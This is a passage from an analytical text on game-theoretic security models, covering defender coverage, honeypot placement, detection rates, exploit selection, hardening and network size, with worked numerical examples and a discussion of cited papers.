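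The result is optimal because the defender cannot improve it by moving protection around. To do better, the defender would need more cover on the node that the attacker strikes. All the protection is already in use, so adding cover to one node in the set means taking it from another. The attacker then prefers the node that lost cover, and the defender is worse off. If the loop stops because a target has full cover, that target cannot receive any more, and adding cover elsewhere only leads the attacker to strike that target.

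ORIGAMI computes the defender's coverage from the attacker's payoffs. Its only assumption about the defender's payoffs is that protection helps the defender at every target.

### Protection that sometimes fails

So far an attack on a protected node has always failed. Real detectors miss some attacks. Suppose that protection stops an attack with probability d, which Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy call the effectiveness of the defence. An attack on node j then does w_j(1 − d x_j) of damage on average. Setting this equal to L for every node in the attack set gives

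x_j = (1 − L/w_j)/d and L = (k − d)/H.

The attack probabilities keep the same formula. With d = 1 the basic solution returns.

At d = 0.5, each step of levelling takes twice as much coverage. Bringing A down to B takes 0.5 of a unit instead of 0.25, and bringing both down to C would take 1.67 units in all, more than the defender has. The attack set therefore shrinks to A and B, with coverage of 0.71 and 0.29, and L rises from 6.46 to 9.0. The defender no longer covers C, although its value is unchanged.

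When protection is less effective, the defender concentrates effort on fewer nodes. The most valuable nodes need more effort before they become less attractive to the attacker, and the defender has to deal with them before protecting others.

When one node is worth much more than the others, both sides may concentrate entirely on it. If the database is worth 30, the mail server is worth 10 and d is 0.5, an attack on the database does 10.5 of damage even when the defender always protects it, while an attack on the unprotected mail server does 7. The attacker therefore always attacks the database, and the defender always protects it. This is an exception to Chen and Leneutre's statement that a rational attacker never simply goes for the most valuable node. The exception can also arise in their own model if detection is poor enough and one node is worth much more than the rest.

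### Detection rates, false alarms and the number of defenders

In Chen and Leneutre's game, the defender runs an intrusion detection system, which is software that checks a node for signs of an attack. The system has a detection rate, the chance that it flags a real attack on a monitored node, and a false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags harmless activity. The attacker loses the node's value if the attack is detected and gains it otherwise, and the defender's payoffs are the reverse. The cost of attacking a node is a fixed share c of its value.

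With d for the detection rate, the attacker's expected gain from striking node j is V_j(1 − 2d x_j − c). The 2 is there because detection turns a gain of V_j into a loss of V_j. The expected gain reaches zero when

x_j = (1 − c)/(2d).

A defender with enough monitors watches every node equally often, whatever its value, and the attacker then gains nothing by attacking any of them. Full deterrence of n nodes takes at least n(1 − c)/(2d) units of monitoring. In Chen and Leneutre's example of a high-security network with ten nodes, the defender must monitor each node with probability 0.556, which takes six monitors, and adding more would bring no benefit.

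Node values matter when the defender has fewer monitors than this minimum. The defender must then choose which nodes to watch, there is again an attack set, and the most valuable nodes get the most cover. With a single monitor in the same ten-node network, the attack set contains only the six most valuable nodes. It contains only the top four in a second example, a public wireless network where attacks and monitoring are both costly and detection is weaker. If 2d is less than 1 − c, even one monitor on every node cannot achieve full deterrence, because the attacker profits from attacking a node that is watched all the time.

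False alarms work on the attacker's side of the equilibrium. A defender with monitors to spare watches a node only if the attack probability is high enough to repay the cost of monitoring and of false alarms. With b for the false-alarm rate, and with c_m and c_f for the costs of monitoring and of a false alarm as shares of the node's value, the break-even attack probability is

y = (c_m + b c_f)/(2d + b c_f).

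Chen and Leneutre conclude that the defender does better to switch the monitor off if attacks are rarer than this threshold. A noisy or expensive detector raises the threshold, letting the attacker strike more often, while a higher detection rate lowers it.

In a further test, the defender misjudged the detector's accuracy. An error of up to 25 per cent in the false-alarm rate made a negligible difference to the payoffs, as one would expect, because that rate doesn't enter the attacker's payoffs and so doesn't affect coverage. The same error in the detection rate changed payoffs by 5 to 11 per cent, and overestimating the rate always hurt the defender more than underestimating it. A defender in doubt should therefore assume the lower detection rate. These results come from two invented networks of ten nodes, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

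Several monitors can watch one node at once and raise the alarm when a set number of them agree. Adding monitors raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and requiring more of them to agree lowers both. In the high-security example, one monitor per node at a time was best. In the wireless example, it was best for two monitors to watch each node together 70 per cent of the time, and the defender needed 15 monitors for ten nodes.

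### When protection costs money

Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy add a price, g, for each unit of protection the defender uses, and let the defender leave some unused. Protecting node j is then worthwhile only if the damage it prevents, d y_j w_j, is at least g. In their example with five radio channels, raising the price of protection from 5 to 15 per cent of each channel's capacity cut the number of protected channels from three to one.

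A defender who could decline to use Park and Dagher's honeypot, which costs 7, would usually do so on the four-node network with phishing everywhere. The honeypot is worth its cost on node A only if the attacker strikes A at least half the time (7/14 = 0.5), and on node B only if the attacker strikes B at least two-thirds of the time. The attacker can't do both, so the defender protects only A. At equilibrium, the defender places the honeypot on A a quarter of the time and otherwise doesn't use it, while the attacker divides attacks equally between A and B.

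The defender's total cost is then 12.25 per attack, made up of 10.5 in damage and 1.75 for the honeypot. With the compulsory honeypot, the total is 13.46. The honeypot looked worth buying on the two-node network but is a poor purchase here, because it can catch only an attacker who comes to its node, and the attacker now has more nodes to choose from.

### The simulated game is equivalent to a zero-sum game

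The non-zero-sum form of Park and Dagher's game does not change the strategies, even when exploits have different costs. They present this form as their game's main difference from earlier work on cyber deception, and argue that it is more realistic.

Let the honeypot be on node i and the attack on node j. Write D_ij for the defender's payoff and A_ij for the attacker's. In every cell of the two payoff matrices, the expected damage appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels in the sum:

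D_ij + A_ij = V − C_H − C_j.

The right-hand side depends on j, the attacker's choice, but not on i, so it can be written as S_j. A second game with the same attacker payoffs, but with defender payoffs D_ij − S_j, is zero-sum because D_ij − S_j = −A_ij.

The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, so the attacker's best responses are too. For any attack probabilities y, the defender's payoff from every honeypot position is lower in the second game by the same amount, the average of S_j weighted by y. This doesn't change which positions are best, so the defender's best responses are also the same. The two games therefore have the same equilibria.

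The proof still holds if the attacker may abstain or the defender may go without the honeypot, options that Park and Dagher mention but leave out. Abstaining adds a column in which the two players' payoffs also sum to an amount that doesn't depend on i. Going without the honeypot adds a row in which the sum is C_H higher. Subtracting C_H from the attacker's payoffs in that row doesn't change how the attacker's options compare, by the same argument with the players exchanged. Games that reduce to zero-sum in this way are called strategically zero-sum, a class that Moulin and Vial defined in 1978.

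Because of this equivalence, the game can be solved as a zero-sum game, either by linear programming, which is standard and fast, or by the levelling procedure in ORIGAMI. The exponential growth in computing time with network size in Park and Dagher's tests came from their method, not from the problem itself.

### Interchangeable equilibria

Many security games are further from zero-sum than this. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets that the attacker values equally, where the defender gains 1, 2 and 3 from catching the attacker at the first, second and third. Adding or subtracting constants cannot turn this into a zero-sum game. At equilibrium the defender covers each target with probability one-third, even though a capture at the third is worth most, and the attacker strikes them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

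They proved that this holds for any security game with a single attack. Replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's leaves the defender's equilibrium strategies unchanged. Only the attack probabilities change, and a simple rescaling converts one set into the other. The defender weighs each target by its attack probability multiplied by the benefit of covering it, so a smaller probability can offset a larger benefit.

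Because of this link, security games share a property of zero-sum games. If a game has several equilibria, any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. The defender therefore avoids a risk found in some other games, where two players who pick strategies from different equilibria can both end up badly, like two drivers who follow different rules about which side of the road to use.

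The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's may not be. In one two-target game, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always cover the first target, which makes the attacker indifferent between the two. The defender averages 1 if the attacker always strikes the first target. If the attacker strikes the second one-third of the time, which is also an equilibrium, the defender averages two-thirds and can do nothing to prevent the lower payoff.

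Korzhyk and colleagues show that when any unit of protection can cover any one target, the defender's strategy is unique unless the attacker's equilibrium payoff exactly equals the payoff from striking some covered target. The attacker's strategy is also unique if the equilibrium payoff does not equal the payoff from striking any target, covered or uncovered. On the four-node network, the attacker's equilibrium payoff is 3.46. Striking a covered node yields −3, and striking an uncovered one yields 11, 7.5, 4 or 0.5, so both sides' strategies are unique.

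### When committing first changes nothing

In the Stackelberg model, the defender commits to a mixed strategy first. An attacker who can see its probabilities does not need to know the defender's payoffs, unlike an attacker in the Nash model. The defender never does worse by committing than in a Nash equilibrium, because the defender can always commit to the equilibrium strategy.

Korzhyk and colleagues' proof that every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy covers games with a single attack and needs one condition, that a unit able to protect a group of targets together can also protect any part of the group. Suppose a committed strategy left the attacker with more than the minimum possible payoff. The defender could then start from the strategy that achieves the minimum and slightly trim cover on the targets the attacker favoured under the original commitment. The attacker would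 still favour those targets, but they would have more cover than before, so the original commitment was not the best one. The condition is needed because it lets the defender trim cover on one target without changing the cover on others in its group.

Checkpoints that each guard one terminal meet the condition, but air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. On a computer network, a monitor that always sees the traffic of two servers together would not meet it either.

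Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with four targets in which the defender's single unit must cover either the first two or the last two. The attacker never wants to attack the last two, and the defender would much prefer an attack on the first target to one on the second. A defender who commits to a strategy the attacker can observe covers the first pair only half the time, because more cover would push the attacker to the second target. If the attacker can't observe the strategy, covering the first pair less doesn't influence the attacker's choice, so the defender covers it all the time and the attacker strikes the second target.

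Simulations of 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings measured how often the Stackelberg and Nash models disagree. With one attack and defensive units that each had to cover two or three targets together, fewer than 6 per cent of the games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not part of any Nash equilibrium. That share fell to zero as the number of permitted target groupings grew.

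Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who is unsure whether the attacker has been watching. With some probability, the attacker knows how likely the defender is to protect each target; otherwise, the attacker chooses without that information. A defender strategy that is optimal both when the attacker always observes and when the attacker never does remains an equilibrium strategy for every value of that probability, so a defender whose units each cover one target doesn't need to estimate it.

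### Several attacks at once

The two models disagreed much more often in the random games with two or three simultaneous attacks. This held across a wide range of the other settings, even where each unit covered a single target.

One of their examples has three targets, one unit of protection and two attacks. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked while uncovered and 10 if it is attacked while covered. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked while uncovered and nothing if it is covered. The attacker gains a little more from the first target than from the others.

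If the attacker can see the coverage probabilities, the defender tries to deter an attack on the first target. Covering it with probability two-thirds and each of the others with probability one-sixth is just enough. The two attacks then fall on the second and third targets, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the attacker can't see the probabilities, covering the first target has no deterrent effect and would reduce the loss from an attack there by only 1, while covering either of the others would reduce it by 3. The defender therefore splits the unit of coverage between the second and third targets, the first is always attacked, and the average loss is 12.5.

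A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the odds that each target is covered has no safe choice. Cover meant to deter is wasted if the attacker can't see it, and the two models lead to opposite choices about the first target. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what the defender should do in this case.

The conflict depends on the defender and the attacker caring about different things, but on the four-node network with equal exploit costs, the attacker gains what the defender loses, apart from the fixed cost of the exploits, so committing first still changes nothing. With two simultaneous attacks on different nodes, the defender's probabilities stay at 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 and 0. The attacker's probabilities double to 0.46, 0.62 and 0.92, and the defender's loss doubles to 12.92. With three attacks, the attacker's probabilities would have to triple, but node C's would then be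 1.38, which is impossible. The single-attack solution therefore no longer applies, and the defender has to solve the game again.

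## What happens when an exploit becomes more likely to succeed?

In Park and Dagher's simulation, raising one exploit's success probability lowered the defender's payoff and raised the attacker's. They assigned exploits to nodes at random, so their averages combine games where the exploit improved on every node with games where it improved on only some. The equilibrium formulas treat these cases separately, and the defender should respond differently to each. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the four-node network with one unit of protection, where phishing succeeds with probability 0.7 and costs 3.

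### An exploit that improves on every node

Suppose phishing becomes more reliable everywhere, perhaps because attackers get a better tool for writing deceptive emails. Expected damage is V_j P, so it rises by the same percentage on all four nodes, and so does the equilibrium loss. The coverage formula, x_j = 1 − L/w_j, contains only the ratio of the two, which stays the same. The attack probabilities depend only on how the nodes' expected damages compare, and that doesn't change either. Both sides keep their old odds, and the loss rises in proportion to P:

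L = P(k − 1)/(sum of 1/V_j over the attack set) = 9.23P.

Each node in the attack set has an exposed value of 9.23. Exposed value is (1 − x_j)V_j, the node's value times the chance that it is unprotected. For A it is 0.46 × 20, and for C it is 0.92 × 10. With one unit of protection, the defender can't bring the highest exposed value in this network below 9.23, whatever exploit the attacker uses.

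The attacker's net gain is 9.23P − 3, where P is the probability that the exploit succeeds and 3 is the cost of an attempt. If P rises by a tenth, from 0.7 to 0.77, the loss also rises by a tenth, but the attacker's net gain rises by 19 per cent because the cost of an attempt doesn't change.

### The deterrence threshold

At P = 0.325, an attack does 3 units of damage on average, which equals its cost. Below that, every attack costs more than it gains on average, so a rational attacker stays away if it has that option. More generally, an exploit with cost C and success probability P breaks even when the exposed value is C/P, and the defender can deter it if C/P is more than 9.23.

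As P falls past the threshold, the defender's loss drops abruptly from 3 per attack to zero, because attacks stop. A defender that already has its protection doesn't need to know whether P is above or below the threshold, because the equilibrium odds make the highest exposed value as low as possible and so deter the attacker whenever any odds can. At P = 0.3, covering A half the time and B a third of the time is enough to deter attacks, which leaves a sixth of the unit unused. At 0.15 or less, even an unprotected A isn't worth attacking.

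When protection costs money, the defender must also consider whether deterrence is worth the cost. Suppose the defender can choose whether to use a honeypot, pays 7 whenever one is in place, and can show the attacker the placement odds before the attack. At P = 0.3, deterrence requires having a honeypot in place 83% of the time, at an average cost of 5.83. Without protection, the attacker strikes A and causes 6 in damage, so deterrence is barely worth the cost. Above P = 0.306, deterrence costs more than the damage it prevents, although it remains possible up to P = 0.325.

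The defender does better here by committing first to a strategy the attacker can see. If the attacker can't see how likely a honeypot is and stays away, the defender has no reason to keep paying for one, and once the defender stops, the attacker returns. At P = 0.3 and a honeypot price of 3, a defender who commits first pays 2.5 and suffers no attacks. If the two sides choose at the same time, damage and honeypots together cost the defender 5.25. Korzhyk and colleagues' proof that committing first changes nothing doesn't apply, because their defender pays nothing extra for using a unit of protection.

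Majumdar and Chavan (2026) draw the same line between possible and worthwhile deterrence in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. An attacker and a defender race to find a flaw in an AI system, each at a certain rate. If the attacker wins, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it. The attacker sees the defender's rates of discovery and repair before choosing how much effort to spend searching. The attacker gives up when

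discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's benefit × search productivity)/cost of effort.

The benefit is per unit of time that the flaw stays usable. Search productivity, the rate of discovery per unit of effort, plays the part that success probability plays in the four-node game. With the repair rate fixed, full deterrence is the defender's best choice only if a unit of discovery costs no more than

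(defender's loss × cost of effort)/(2 × attacker's benefit × search productivity).

Deterring a more productive attacker takes more defence, and is worthwhile only if the price of defence is lower. The defender may then rationally buy some protection and accept that attacks will continue.

Majumdar and Chavan varied the cost of the attacker's effort from 0.125 to 8, with illustrative values for the other parameters. At the lowest cost, the defender spent only on faster repair. At a cost of 0.25, the defender bought both repair and discovery, and the attacker still succeeded 58 per cent of the time. The attacker succeeded no less often against a defender who could buy only discovery, and each compromise lasted more than twice as long. Deterrence became the defender's best choice at a cost of 0.6, and from 4 upwards the defender needed to buy nothing. Spending on discovery rose and then fell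 as the attacker's cost increased, because an attacker facing high costs takes less effort to deter.

### An exploit that improves on one node

Now suppose phishing becomes more reliable only on node C, where its success probability rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Expected damage at C rises from 7 to 8. The new equilibrium is:

| | Coverage of A, B, C | Attack probability of A, B, C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
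| 0.7 on every node | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.46 | 6.46 |
| 0.8 on C, 0.7 elsewhere | 0.51, 0.35, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.33, 0.43 | 6.86 |

When an exploit against C becomes more likely to succeed, the defender covers C more and the attacker strikes it less often, because the probability of attacking a node is inversely proportional to the expected damage there. The defender's loss still rises, because the extra cover for C comes from A and B, leaving them more exposed.

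The size of the rise follows from L = (k − 1)/H, where H is the sum of 1/w_j over the attack set. If w_i rises by 1 per cent, 1/w_i falls by about 1 per cent. Node i's share of H is (1/w_i)/H, which is its attack probability, y_i. So H falls by y_i per cent, and L rises by y_i per cent:

percentage change in loss = y_i × percentage change in node i's success probability.

The attack probabilities add up to 1, so a 1 per cent rise in exploit success on every node raises the loss by 1 per cent, as before. The rule is exact only for small changes. When exploit success at C rises from 0.7 to 0.8, an increase of 14.3 per cent, the rule gives a rise in loss of 0.46 × 14.3, or 6.6 per cent. The true figure is 6.1 per cent because C's attack probability falls as exploit success rises. The same change at A raises the loss by only 3 per cent.

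The rule is a special case of an old result. Gross (1954) proved in *The derivatives of the value of a game*, a RAND memorandum, that the optimal strategies determine how the value of a finite zero-sum game responds to a change in one of its payoffs. Mills found a general formula in 1956, which Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024) set out in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*. The rate at which the game's value changes equals the value of a second game, whose payoffs are the small changes to the original payoffs. In this second game, both players may use only strategies that were optimal before the change.

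When each side has only one optimal strategy, the formula averages the payoff changes, weighted by the old probabilities. In the network game, extra damage at node i matters only if the attacker strikes i while it is unprotected, which happens with probability y_i(1 − x_i). For C this is 0.46 × 0.92, or 0.43, so each extra unit of expected damage there initially raises the defender's expected loss by 0.43. The calculation leaves out changes in either side's strategy because a small shift away from the optimal probabilities has almost no effect on a player's payoff.

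Gross proved the result separately for increases and decreases, which can have different effects in this network. If expected damage at C is exactly 6, the attacker does equally well with or without C, so any probability of attacking C from 0 to 0.5 is optimal. A 1 per cent rise in that damage then increases the loss by half a per cent, while a fall does not change the loss.

### Where hardening pays

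Hardening means making an exploit less likely to work on a node, for example by installing a patch or requiring a second proof of identity at login. Reducing P from 0.7 to 0.6 on C alone lowers the expected damage there from 7 to 6 and the loss from 6.46 to 6.0. Hardening C further doesn't reduce the loss, because the attacker now targets only A and B, which the defender already covers as well as one unit allows.

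The best node to harden depends on how much the work achieves. The table gives the loss after the defender lowers the success probability on one node and leaves it at 0.7 on the others:

| Hardened node | P cut to 0.6 | P cut to 0.35 | P cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (worth 20) | 6.22 | 5.25 | 4.20 |
| B (worth 15) | 6.15 | 4.94 | 4.67 |
| C (worth 10) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| D (worth 5) | 6.46 | 6.46 | 6.46 |

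Slightly lowering an exploit's chance of success does the most good on C, the least valuable node in the attack set, because C attracts the most attacks. Halving that chance does the most good on B, and eliminating it does the most good on A. The last column shows the lowest damage that hardening each node can achieve, since hardening can at most remove the node from the game. Hardening D never helps, because even an exploit that always succeeded there would do only 5 of damage, less than the attacker already gets elsewhere.

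A manager who always hardens the most valuable node first, without considering how much each patch achieves, will sometimes choose badly. The table assumes that a given reduction costs the same on every node. If costs differ, the manager should compare the savings from each job with its price.

In *Designing the Game to Play* (2018), the defender first alters the payoffs of the targets and then plays the resulting security game. *Additive Security Games* (2022) reports that an efficient algorithm can choose the best alterations when there is a single attack and the defender's own payoffs stay fixed.

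*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about D for future mobile networks, where an attacker passes through several components to reach a target. It shows that the defender should put no additional hardening or monitoring on a component that lies off the attacker's best routes, however prominent that component looks. In the worked example, the best defence left several routes equally good for the attacker, just as the nodes of an attack set are.

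Varshney and Wu also show how hardening can change the kind of attacker who remains. A skilled attacker can pay to develop a new route around the defences, and gains whatever the new route yields beyond the best existing one. Hardening the existing routes increases that gain. In an illustration with ten types of attacker, four could profit when the defender's detectors were weakest and none could when they were strongest. Over the same range, the amount an attacker would pay for a new route rose from 0.82 to 1.12. They chose these numbers to show the effect and did not estimate them from real attacks.

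### Which exploit the attacker chooses

So far the attacker has had only one exploit. When it can choose between exploits, the better choice can depend on the node's value. On an unprotected node worth V, the net payoff is 0.8V − 4 for social engineering and 0.7V − 3 for phishing. The difference is 0.1V − 1, so social engineering has the higher payoff on nodes worth more than 10. SQL injection likewise has a higher payoff than malware only on nodes worth more than 10.

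These crossings explain the shift towards phishing and malware on the two less valuable nodes in Park and Dagher's counts. Each pair ties exactly on the node worth 10. Park and Dagher list phishing and malware before the exploits they tie with, so a program that keeps the first of two equal options would choose them.

The simulation picks the best exploit for each node as if the node were unprotected, then calculates the coverage. An attacker who knows there may be a honeypot should compare exploits using the node's exposed value, (1 − x_j)V_j, because attacking a protected node yields nothing but still incurs the full cost. Social engineering is then better only if the exposed value is more than 10.

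If all six exploits are available on every node, the exposed value of each attacked node is 9.23 and the attacker's options are:

| Exploit | Exposed value needed to break even | Net gain at an exposed value of 9.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 4.3 | 3.46 |
| Social engineering | 5.0 | 3.38 |
| SQL injection | 11.7 | −1.46 |
| Malware | 12.5 | −1.31 |
| Ransomware | 26.7 | −5.23 |
| Cryptography | 50.0 | −8.15 |

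On this network, phishing gives the attacker the highest net payoff on every attacked node, including the one worth 20. SQL injection and malware would be profitable on an unprotected node A, but a single honeypot makes them unprofitable everywhere. Ransomware and cryptography would lose money even without a honeypot. On the two-node network, the exposed value is 12, so social engineering nets more than phishing (5.6 compared with 5.4). In general, better coverage lowers the exposed value and favours cheaper exploits.

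Choosing the exploit too early slightly distorts the solution. Under Park and Dagher's rule, the attacker uses social engineering on A and B and phishing on C. The defender's coverage hardly changes, but the attacker nets 3.42 instead of 3.46 and the defender loses 6.93 instead of 6.46. This isn't an equilibrium if the attacker can still change exploits, since switching to phishing on A or B would net 3.49. The rule would be harmless if the exploit it picked were both the most reliable and the lowest-cost one.

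When the attacker has several exploits, making one less reliable can hurt the defender. Suppose staff training reduces the success probability of phishing from 0.7 to 0.6 and leaves social engineering at 0.8. The attacker would now net 2.54 from phishing and 3.38 from social engineering, so it switches to social engineering. The attacker is slightly worse off, but the defender's loss rises from 6.46 to 7.38. The attacker had preferred phishing because it cost less, but social engineering does more damage.

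The defender gains only by weakening both exploits. Halving both success probabilities cuts the loss to 3.23 and leaves the attacker a profit of 0.23 per attack. In practice, training against phishing would probably help against other kinds of manipulation too, so the harmful case may be uncommon. Still, the possibility is a reason to find out what an attacker would do next before spending money on defending against one exploit.

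### What costs change

Raising the attacker's cost equally on every node reduces the attacker's net gain by the same amount but leaves the defender's loss at 6.46. Once phishing itself costs 6.46, the attacker stops attacking.

The same is true when the cost rises on only one node. As the cost of attacking C rises from 3 towards 4, the defender moves cover from C to A and B, and the attacker's net gain falls from 3.46 towards 3.0, at a rate equal to C's attack probability. Attacks on A and B now do less damage and attacks on C do more, but the average loss stays at 6.46. When the cost passes 4, the attacker stops attacking C and the average loss drops to 6.0. Hardening C from 7 to 6 leads to the same result, but the loss falls steadily, so the defender benefits from every partial improvement.

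In Park and Dagher's results, the defender's payoff oddly fell slightly as exploits became more expensive. Unequal changes in cost may explain this. If the cost of phishing alone rises above 3.08, the attacker switches to social engineering, which does more damage. Park and Dagher don't say whether they raised the costs together or one at a time, so this is only a possible explanation.

"Cost" means different things in different models. In *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), a simulator of attacks on large networks, each exploit has a success probability, a running time and a cost. The defender bears this cost, and the attacker counts it as a gain. Raising the cost would have the same effect as raising node values in the four-node game.

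The cost of a honeypot changes nobody's strategy in Park and Dagher's main model, but it affects where honeypots go in their companion paper, because there the defender can place several or none and pays for each one. When Park and Dagher raised the cost from 0 to 10 on a network of 100 nodes with two skilled attackers, the defender's payoff fell throughout. Below a cost of 3, the payoff was about the same whether the attackers had the same target or different ones. The two payoffs diverged between 3 and about 7, then converged again. Park and Dagher conclude that higher costs force the defender to be more selective.

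The defender's best plan depends on the value of the nodes as well as the price of honeypots. The companion model gives each node that isn't a target a fraction of the nearby targets' value, and that fraction shrinks with each step away from them. When it shrank quickly, the best plan was to place no honeypots. The formula for the defender's reward along a whole path subtracts the price of a honeypot twice if it catches an attacker. If the experiments used that formula, they overstate the effect of the price.

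### When the attacker chooses how hard to try

The basic game allows exactly one attack, so a more reliable exploit raises the damage per attack but can't raise the number of attacks. Varshney and Wu let the attacker choose a level of effort, with each additional unit of effort costing more than the last. They use the term yield for the value of the target times the chance of reaching it undetected. The attacker's best effort is the yield divided by a cost parameter, and the defender's loss is effort times yield, so

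loss = yield²/cost parameter.

A higher success probability makes each attack more likely to succeed and also leads the attacker to try harder. In a one-step attack, a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore increases the defender's loss by 31 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if effort stayed the same. Halving the attacker's cost parameter doubles the loss, so attack costs affect the defender even when they are too low to stop the attacks. The loss grows with the square of the success probability because of the assumed shape of the effort cost, but it would rise more than proportionally under any shape that leads the attacker to try harder when attacks are more rewarding.

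Attackers don't always make more attempts when each one is more likely to succeed. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attack and Defense in Cyber-Physical Network Infrastructures* (He, Zhuang and Rao, 2012) examines systems with spare components, which fail if too few components survive. The attacker chooses how many to strike. As the success probability rose, the number of attacks first rose and then fell, because fewer attempts are needed to bring down a very fragile system.

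Spare components also make deterrence easier. If the defender runs two components and needs only one, the attacker must destroy both, which happens with probability P² if each attempt succeeds with probability P. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the attacker values the failure at more than 2C/P², where C is the cost of each attempt. If C is 0.2, this threshold is 1.6 when P is 0.5 and 40, or 25 times as high, when P is 0.1.

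In all these models, the attacker's probability of success on an unprotected target is fixed. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) lets both sides spend money to change the odds of success. It examines how artificial intelligence alters the contest by making attack tools cheap. The attacker's spending makes attacks more potent and wears down the defender's tools. Because a defender who has deployed more tools gives the attacker more to wear down, moderate defensive spending can lead the attacker to spend more. Heavier defensive spending eventually discourages the attacker, unless the defender's tools wear down very easily.

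If the defender's best choice is to spend something, then for a given level of attacker spending the breach probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the asset's value, so an asset worth four times as much is breached half as often. A similar but stronger pattern holds in the four-node game, where a node's exposure is inversely proportional to its value.

Bono also considers an attacker who can choose between a simple attack on one part of a network and a more powerful attack across several parts, which leaves traces that a defender can piece together. Once the defender's skill at piecing them together passes some threshold, the attacker switches to the simple attack. Bono assumes that the more powerful attack is worthwhile when the defender's skill is lowest and not when it is highest, so the argument establishes a threshold only where that holds.

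For an attacker with much to gain, such as a government targeting another country's infrastructure, Bono expects the threshold to change the method of attack but not to stop the attacks. Similarly, in the choice between phishing and social engineering, covering the nodes better can make the attacker switch to a cheaper exploit, but the attacks stop only when no available exploit is worth its cost.

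## Does a larger network help the defender?

In the basic game, adding a node never helps the defender if everything else stays the same, because the attacker can ignore the new node and do as much damage as before. Park and Dagher's simulated defender did better on four nodes than on two, and they concluded that extra nodes dilute the attacker's efforts. But the defender gained because all three of their networks have a total value of 50. Each extra node made the others less valuable, so an attacker with a single attempt could gain less.

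The formula for the equilibrium loss gives the same trend without a simulation. With phishing on every node and one unit of protection, the loss per attack is 8.4 on the two-node network, 6.8 on the three-node network and 6.5 on the four-node network.

Going from three nodes to four cuts node A's value from 25 to 20 and adds node D, worth 5. Node D is neither attacked nor protected, so removing it would leave the loss at 6.46. The loss falls only because node A is worth 5 less. The attacker still targets A, B and C, so adding node D doesn't dilute the attacks.

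### Four kinds of growth

If a network has n equal nodes, each with expected damage w, a defender with m units of protection covers each node m/n of the time, so the loss per attack is w(1 − m/n). The table applies this formula to phishing, with one unit of protection unless stated otherwise. The last row has unequal nodes, so it uses the general formula.

| What grows | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 6 nodes | 10 nodes |
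|---|---|---|---|---|
| A total value of 50 is split equally among more nodes | 8.75 | 6.56 | 4.86 | 3.15 |
| Each new node is worth 10 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 5.83 | 6.3 |
| Each new node is worth 10, with one unit of protection for every two nodes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Two nodes are worth 20, and each new node is worth 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Splitting a fixed total value across more nodes has two opposite effects on the defender. Going from two nodes to ten cuts the coverage of each node from a half to a tenth, but it also cuts the expected damage from an attack on an unprotected node from 17.5 to 3.5, which more than makes up for the lost coverage. The first split, however, hurts the defender. A defender with one node and one perfect unit of protection loses nothing, and dividing that node in two raises the expected loss to 8.75. With eleven nodes, an attack would do only 2.89 of damage on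 average, less than the 3 that phishing costs, so an attacker who can abstain would do so.

A defender could grow the network this way on purpose, for example by dividing a customer database among several servers. That helps only if breaking into one server doesn't open the others.

As nodes of equal value are added, the defender's loss rises towards 7, the expected damage from an attack on an unprotected node. One honeypot prevents an average of 3.5 of damage per attack in a network of two such nodes, but only 0.7 in a network of ten. Adding a more valuable node increases the loss more. For example, adding a node worth 30 to the four-node network raises the loss from 6.46 to 9.33, and the defender stops protecting node C.

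Park and Dagher include the value of the whole network in the defender's payoff. With nodes worth 10 each, that payoff would rise from 9.5 with two nodes to 86.7 with ten, even though the loss per attack would nearly double. The higher payoff would hide the growing loss, because it would come only from owning more nodes. Fixing the network's total value at 50 avoids this confusion, but it also builds in the result that more nodes help.

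Nodes outside the attack set do not change the defender's loss, however many there are. On the four-node network, the defender could add a thousand printers worth 5 each and still lose 6.46 per attack, provided that none of them gives the attacker a way into the other nodes.

If protection grows in proportion to the network, the loss per attack stays constant. This also holds when nodes differ in value, as long as the new nodes have the same mix of values as the old ones. For example, two copies of the four-node network with two units of protection also lose 6.46 per attack.

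Lanier and Vorobeychik studied network growth in CyGym, their simulator of connected devices, where the attacker and defender act over many time steps. The defender can take only one action per step, however large the network is. As the network grew, the attacker compromised more devices and the defender's payoff fell. The defender also scanned for intruders less often, because each scan covered a smaller part of the network but still reduced the defender's payoff. The attacker's payoff fell as well, since it took longer to find the domain controller, the server that manages logins and gives the attacker the largest reward. The basic game leaves out this loss to both sides because its attacker knows every node's value from the start.

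### More attacks at once

Even if the loss per attack stays constant as a network grows, the defender's total loss rises if larger networks attract more attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, argue that the usual assumption that an attacker has one target and a fixed capacity to attack rarely holds in practice. The number of servers under attack often grows as an intruder takes over more machines to attack from.

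On the four-node network, with one unit of protection and each attack on a different node, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Attacks at once | Coverage of A, B, C, D | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08, 0 | 6.46 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.08, 0 | 12.92 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 18.38 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 21 |

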